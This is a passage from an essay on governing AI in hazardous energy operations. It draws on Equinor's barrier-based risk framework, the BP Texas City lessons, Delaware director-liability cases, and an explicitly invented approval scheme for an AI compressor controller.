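Suppose the typical error used to be 600 MW and NESO held three times that in reserve, or 1,800 MW. If the error halves, the same rule gives 900 MW. If unexpected fog then makes the forecast wrong by 1,500 MW, the new reserve would fall 600 MW short, though the old one would have covered the gap. NESO may well set its reserve more carefully than this. The published results give the reduction in forecast error and the money saved, but a grid company deciding how much reserve to give up would need to know how wrong the forecast was on its worst days.

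NESO is also working on a system that is closer to controlling the grid. According to Xinhua, the Grand Optimiser project aims to improve how NESO directs power plants and batteries by having several digital models work together over different timescales. NESO would need to check the models' instructions together before sending them, for the same reason as with the agents at Fadhili.

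## Approval and accountability inside companies

DNV's Graham Faiz would hold whoever authorised an AI system responsible for an outage it causes. That person can be hard to identify in a large energy company, where an engineer proposes the system, a supplier trains it and a site manager accepts it, while executives and directors may hear only about the savings. Equinor let Novos spread across its rigs without qualifying it, and has since published a framework for treating AI as part of major-accident prevention.

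### Equinor's framework

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three specialists in Equinor's safety technology unit, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that most methods for assessing AI risk overlook the plant itself. Some only test how well a model predicts in laboratory-like conditions. Others are so comprehensive, with hundreds of entries, that a company would struggle to comply. Their framework starts with the barriers an installation already has and assesses how the AI affects each one.

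For technical and operational barriers, they describe three roles that AI can have.

| Role of the AI | Equinor's example | What it might do at a gas compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a technical barrier | Shuts down equipment as an accident develops | Stops the compressor when it detects a leak |
| Affects how well a technical barrier works | Monitors barriers and looks for anomalies | Warns that a shutdown valve is closing more slowly |
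| Affects how well people do a safety-critical task | Diagnoses the plant when alarms flood the control room | Shows staff which of forty alarms came first |

For each role, the company considers what could go wrong with the model, with the way people use it, and with the organisation around it, such as confusion about who does what, no budget for maintaining the model, or nobody accountable for the result. Ringstad and colleagues also ask whether a company should measure the performance of the model alone, the person alone, or both together. The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose staff diagnose 85% of faults correctly on their own, the model 90%, and staff using the model 80%, because they reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. A company that tested only the model would approve a tool that makes its staff less accurate.

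The framework fits closed-loop control less well. A controller that pushes a compressor too hard can cause the event the barriers are meant to prevent, but it is not a barrier and does not help anyone operate one. A company using the framework would have to add such a controller to the bowtie diagram as a threat.

Ringstad and colleagues draw on barrier management and research into how people work with automation. They offer building blocks rather than a step-by-step procedure, report no trial on an installation, and acknowledge that practical tools still need work. In late 2025, Ringstad presented the subject to offshore regulators and included AI agents (*Digitalization in major accident prevention*, 2025).

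An abandoned project gives better evidence of what Equinor does in practice. In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, who co-wrote the framework and heads organisational safety and human factors at Equinor, describes an AI assistant meant for a control room. Equinor tested it in a simulator with the staff who would have used it, found its decisions too unreliable, and dropped the project. Ludvigsen does not say how many tests Equinor ran or how reliable the assistant had to be. He wants to keep machine learning out of Equinor's control systems until the company can document that it is reliable and that people can stay in control.

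Equinor also keeps a register of more than 150 AI tools, whereas Havtil found that many companies did not fully know what AI they had. A list of names and suppliers would be of little use in an emergency, so the register should also record which barriers each tool could weaken, who owns it, which version is running, what limits apply, who can switch it off and when its approval runs out. Someone other than the tool's developer should check the entry on barriers, because it determines how much scrutiny the tool gets.

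### The industry's own principles

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers, the industry's global trade body, published principles for responsible AI on 20 April 2026. The 18-page document covers transparency in decisions, compliance with regulations, operational safety and governance structures, and includes guidelines for implementation (IOGP, 2026). Apart from operational safety, these topics are not specific to oil and gas. A company still has to turn each one into something a person can check. For a compressor, transparency might mean that staff can see which readings made the AI change the speed, and governance might mean that the register names the person who can stop it.

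Five weeks later, IOGP issued *Vision-AI guidelines for HSSE applications* (2026), which covers one technology, cameras that use AI to spot hazards to health, safety, security and the environment. It gives companies a common way to classify and record what the cameras detect, so they can compare results. IOGP's *Strengthening HSSE through Vision-AI* reports that success at member companies often depended on governance, leadership and the trust of the workforce. IOGP asks companies to decide which problem they want to solve and how they will measure success, and to use the cameras to support workers rather than watch them.

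The cameras are meant to detect hazards such as missing protective equipment, people standing in the path of moving loads, and blocked escape routes. Most of these hazards threaten one or a few workers at a time. Preventing such injuries is worthwhile, but a board could learn almost nothing about whether the plant's relief valves work from a fall in the number of missing helmets. BP mistakenly treated its injury figures as evidence of process safety in a similar way.

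### What BP's injury rates hid

On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded. Fifteen people died, all of them in or near temporary trailers, and about 180 were injured. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that a gauge had shown less than nine feet of liquid, and falling, while the actual level rose to 158 feet. Supervisors had known of problems with the gauge but had signed off on equipment checks that had not been done.

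From 2002, BP's own audits and studies found serious safety problems at its Texas City refinery. Executives in London, including at least one member of the executive board, received the findings. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

Cost-cutting had also reduced control-room staffing. After BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999, the refinery went from two control-room staff for that area to one, and later gave the remaining person a third unit to run. A 2003 hazard review recommended a second person during start-ups, but BP never acted on it. The investigators wanted OSHA to require a management-of-change review for staffing and budget cuts as well as for equipment changes, much as the offshore rules now require one for changes in personnel.

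BP set up an independent panel at the investigators' urging. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had reduced personal injuries and had taken this as a sign that process safety was sound too. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents are common, so their rate soon drops when habits improve. An untested alarm causes no injuries until it is needed, so the injury rate does not reveal the danger beforehand.

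BP also combined data from its refineries, so executives at the next level up no longer saw each refinery separately. Suppose four refineries are late with 1% of their safety-critical tests and a fifth is late with 21%. The average is 5%, so executives could mistake a serious problem at one refinery for a modest problem at all five.

More reporting alone would not have fixed BP's safety oversight. The Baker Panel found that BP's audits focused more on whether the required management systems existed than on whether they worked, and that the same findings recurred in later audits. Head office had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives. The board monitored process safety but relied on what managers presented. The panel recommended that an independent monitor also report to the board every year for at least five years.

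The panel was looking for faults, judged BP against a standard of excellence rather than legal requirements, and did not investigate the cause of the explosion. Its report therefore can't show that BP was worse than its competitors, and the panel doubted that these problems were limited to BP.

Energy companies now publish AI figures that could mislead a board in the same way. Offshore Engineer's *Equinor’s AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026) reports the value AI brought Equinor and its partners in 2025, along with more than 100 further uses the company has identified. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has more than 200 AI applications deployed or under development and has trained over 40,000 employees in AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Adnoc expands AI across energy operations, with 70 robotic use cases* (2026). These figures measure activity and money,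 but a director assessing the risk of major accidents needs to know how many AI systems can move equipment at each site, how many are overdue for review, and how often a safety system had to act while one of them was in control.

### What directors must ask, and what the law requires

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) groups the duties of leaders of hazardous companies under leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence, and action. Leaders may delegate tasks but remain accountable for the result. The guidance includes a self-assessment, which leaders should answer themselves before discussing it with their staff. Many of its questions apply to AI with little change.

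| OECD's question to senior leaders | The same question about closed-loop AI |
|---|---|
| Does a designated board member have responsibility for process safety? | Does that person see reports on AI that moves equipment? |
| Do audits check that procedures control risk, as well as compliance? | Has anyone tested whether staff can take over when the AI fails? |
| Do incentive schemes encourage production at the expense of process safety? | Does anyone who approves the AI earn a bonus from its savings? |
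| Does the company remain an "intelligent customer" when it contracts work out? | Could its own engineers find a mistake in the supplier's tests? |

The OECD also wants leaders to seek out bad news. It commends organisations that stop and investigate when something seems slightly wrong, and that accept more false alarms as a result. For AI, that would mean praising a shift crew that switches off an AI controller because they suspect a problem, even if it turns out to have been working correctly.

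The guidance is voluntary, but directors of British plants may encounter it during an inspection. Britain's major-hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authorities, examine companies' leadership using their *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022), which incorporates key parts of the guidance and lessons from Texas City and Deepwater Horizon.

In the United States, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee such risks. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the most influential rules. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and the cases that followed it, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must not consciously ignore the reports they receive.

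*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the board's oversight of food safety at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker linked to a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. The court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" and the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

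Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings came before any trial, so the judges took the allegations as true and never decided whether the directors were liable.

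It is very hard to hold directors liable, because shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to set up oversight or knowingly ignored the warnings it produced. Carelessness or a poor decision is not enough. If a refinery's board discussed process safety every quarter, asked about its AI controllers and approved one that later contributed to an explosion, its directors would probably not be liable. They would face a much greater risk of liability if the board had never arranged to hear about process safety.

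Neither case concerned AI, and neither suggests that directors must understand each model. For an energy company, the sensible reading is that process safety is mission critical, so the board's regular reports on it should cover any AI that could cause a major accident or disable a barrier. A board can meet this duty and still fall well short of the OECD guidance that leaders should be competent as well as honest.

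### An illustrative approval for a compressor

The following case is an invented illustration of how a company could divide these responsibilities.

A gas plant has a large centrifugal compressor, which raises the pressure of gas with spinning wheels. If too little gas flows through it, the flow can reverse violently. This reversal, called surge, can damage bearings and seals and release gas. To prevent it, an anti-surge controller opens a recycle valve that sends some of the gas back through the compressor. Compressing the same gas twice wastes energy, so a supplier offers an AI controller that adjusts the compressor's speed every few seconds and lets the machine run closer to surge.

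Flow is measured here on a scale where surge begins at 100 units. The plant now keeps the flow at 115 or more, and the supplier proposes lowering that minimum to 107. Each unit of reduction saves $100,000 a year, so the proposal would save $800,000 a year.

| Person | Evidence they see | Power to stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, an energy engineer | Supplier's results, expected savings, and the effect of the worst possible command | Can withdraw the proposal |
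| Accountable owner, the operations manager | All test results, maintenance budget, monthly performance | Can switch it off at any time |
| Independent technical authority, a compressor specialist | Raw test data, failed cases, equipment drawings, and direct access to the supplier's engineers | Can veto the proposal or suspend approval |
| Worker representatives: control-room staff and an elected safety delegate | HAZOP, simulator results and workload study | Staff can switch it off without asking; the delegate can suspend the trial until the owner and technical authority have answered an objection |
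| Site manager | Overdue maintenance, staffing, other work planned at the time | Can refuse or end its use on the site |
| Executive in charge of operations | Unresolved objections and experience at other sites | Can stop it at every site |
| Board's safety committee | Closed-loop AI at each site, vetoes, overdue reviews and serious events | Can order a halt across the company |

The proposer first registers the system and describes what would happen if it sent the worst possible speed command at the worst moment. The operations manager then accepts ownership in writing. Some official guidance asks only for a more senior owner. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, which the department has since updated and simplified, called for an overall owner of a company's AI use. Such a person can run the register but is unlikely to know that a particular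 recycle valve has been sticking. The compressor needs an owner who knows such details and whose bonus does not depend on the energy saved.

The technical authority reports to the company's chief engineer, not to the site. The Baker Panel singled out the engineering authority at each of BP's refineries as a good practice. This independence matters more with AI because, as Havtil has warned, companies' fear of being left behind can lead them to give safety a lower priority.

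The specialist asks how fast the flow can fall. In a bad upset, it drops by four units a second, and the recycle valve needs two seconds to take effect, so the flow falls by eight units before anything stops it. Starting from 107, it would reach 99, which is already in surge. The flow meter can also read three units too high, so the specialist sets the minimum at 112, which leaves 112 − 8 − 3 = 101, enough to avoid surge. The higher minimum reduces the annual saving from $800,000 to $300,000.

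The specialist also finds that the AI and the anti-surge controller would share a flow meter. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* calls for detection that is entirely independent of any software that may have caused the problem. The company therefore installs a second meter for the anti-surge controller, keeps that controller on separate hardware, and gives the AI no access to the recycle valve.

Control-room staff then try the system in a simulator while a gas alarm sounds elsewhere in the plant. They have to go through three screens to switch the AI off, and the safety delegate objects. The project team adds a physical off button and repeats the test.

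The site manager allows the trial to begin once the overdue test of the recycle valve is complete. For three months the AI only recommends compressor speeds. It then controls the compressor on day shifts, when the specialist is available, and finally around the clock. The owner and the technical authority must both agree to each step. Trend's *Oil and gas sector aims to predict risks in advance* reports that a manager at an AI institute founded by Azerbaijan's state oil company also argued for moving to closed-loop systems in stages, at a conference in Baku in June 2026.

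If the specialist refuses approval, the executive can't overrule the decision but can ask a second independent engineer to review it. The board's committee sees both opinions. The committee decides which kinds of AI must go through this process and checks that nobody has avoided it, but it does not approve this compressor.

The approval also includes a warning limit of nine recycle valve openings in a month. Before the trial, sudden upsets made the valve open about four times a month. If these openings occur independently, that rate would produce nine or more in about one month in fifty. If the AI doubled the rate, there would be nine or more in about two months out of five. Nine openings in a month are therefore a good reason to stop and investigate. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for a long time, so the owner should also look at the trend over a whole year.

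Any of these events ends the approval and returns the compressor to its conventional controls until the company has completed a new review:

- The supplier changes the model outside the agreed update procedure.
- The plant changes the compressor wheels, flow meters, recycle valve or type of gas.
- Someone wants a lower flow limit, or wants the AI to control the recycle valve.
- The site reduces control-room staffing or gives the same staff another unit to watch.
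- The recycle valve opens nine or more times in a month.
- Twelve months pass.

### Sharing responsibility with the supplier

Ludvigsen objects when technology companies call a product suitable for safety-critical work as long as a person monitors it, because that condition shifts responsibility to the user. In Havtil's interview, he compares people who trust a system too much to drivers in eastern Norway who follow their satellite navigation onto a ski trail and keep going until the car gets stuck.

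The supplier of an AI that controls a compressor's speed could add a contract clause that requires "continuous supervision by qualified personnel". The AI changes the speed every few seconds, so nobody could check each command, and the clause would protect the supplier without protecting the plant. The technical authority should treat a condition that staff can't meet as a fault in the product.

A better division of responsibility follows what each company knows. The supplier knows which gases and flows the model was trained on, where it failed in testing, and when it last changed. The operating company knows when a new well will bring heavier gas, and that the recycle valve is ageing. The supplier should therefore answer for the model's performance within a stated range, and for disclosing its failures and changes. The operating company should answer for keeping the compressor within that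 range, and for what happens if the model fails anyway. If heavier gas arrives and nobody tells the supplier, the operating company is responsible for the failure. If the supplier retrains the model on data from another plant without telling the operating company, the supplier has broken the contract, but the operating company still has to keep its people safe.

A contract can make the supplier pay for a wrecked compressor, but it cannot transfer the operating company's legal duty to run the plant safely. The OECD tells leaders to consider the risks that contractors and suppliers bring. In separate guidance on due diligence for AI, it recommends that company policies cover business relationships as well as the company's own use of AI. Small companies will find this hard because they may lack both an engineer who can challenge the supplier and the buying power to demand the test data. They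 could share a specialist with other plants or hire an independent one. If they can do neither, they should choose a product that only gives advice.

### Signatures without challenge

Engineers may reasonably object that an approval with seven roles produces little besides paperwork. BP had audits, standards and many staff supporting process safety, yet its supervisors still signed for checks that nobody had done. The three hazard studies at Geismar were also ineffective. More signatures can even make matters worse, because each person assumes that someone else has checked.

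Suppose the compressor proposal contains one serious flaw, and each of six reviewers has an even chance of spotting it. If all six check the proposal independently, the chance that everyone misses the flaw is 1 in 64. If five of them trust the technical authority instead, the chance rises to 1 in 2, and their signatures add only delay and a false sense of safety.

The remedy is to give each person a different question and the evidence to answer it. The specialist checks whether the valve can act in time, control-room staff check whether they can switch the AI off, and the site manager checks which maintenance is late. Anyone without a question of their own should not sign. The most effective challenge in the published record on Equinor's AI was a simulator session with the people who would have used the assistant, and it ended the project.

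The other half of the objection is that reviews take too much staff time. If seven people each spent two days a year on every tool, reviewing 150 AI tools would take 2,100 working days, or about ten full-time jobs. Most of those tools probably translate documents, plan wells or do other work far from live equipment. If ten of them can move equipment or weaken a safety barrier, full reviews of those ten would take 140 days a year, and the rest can each have a short check by one person who did not build the tool.

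A company can also measure whether its reviewers challenge proposals. It can count how many they reject or change, and investigate if there are none. It can occasionally insert a known error into a practice application, such as a valve response time of four seconds where the drawings specify two, and see who notices. A board would learn more from these tests than from the number of approvals completed on time.
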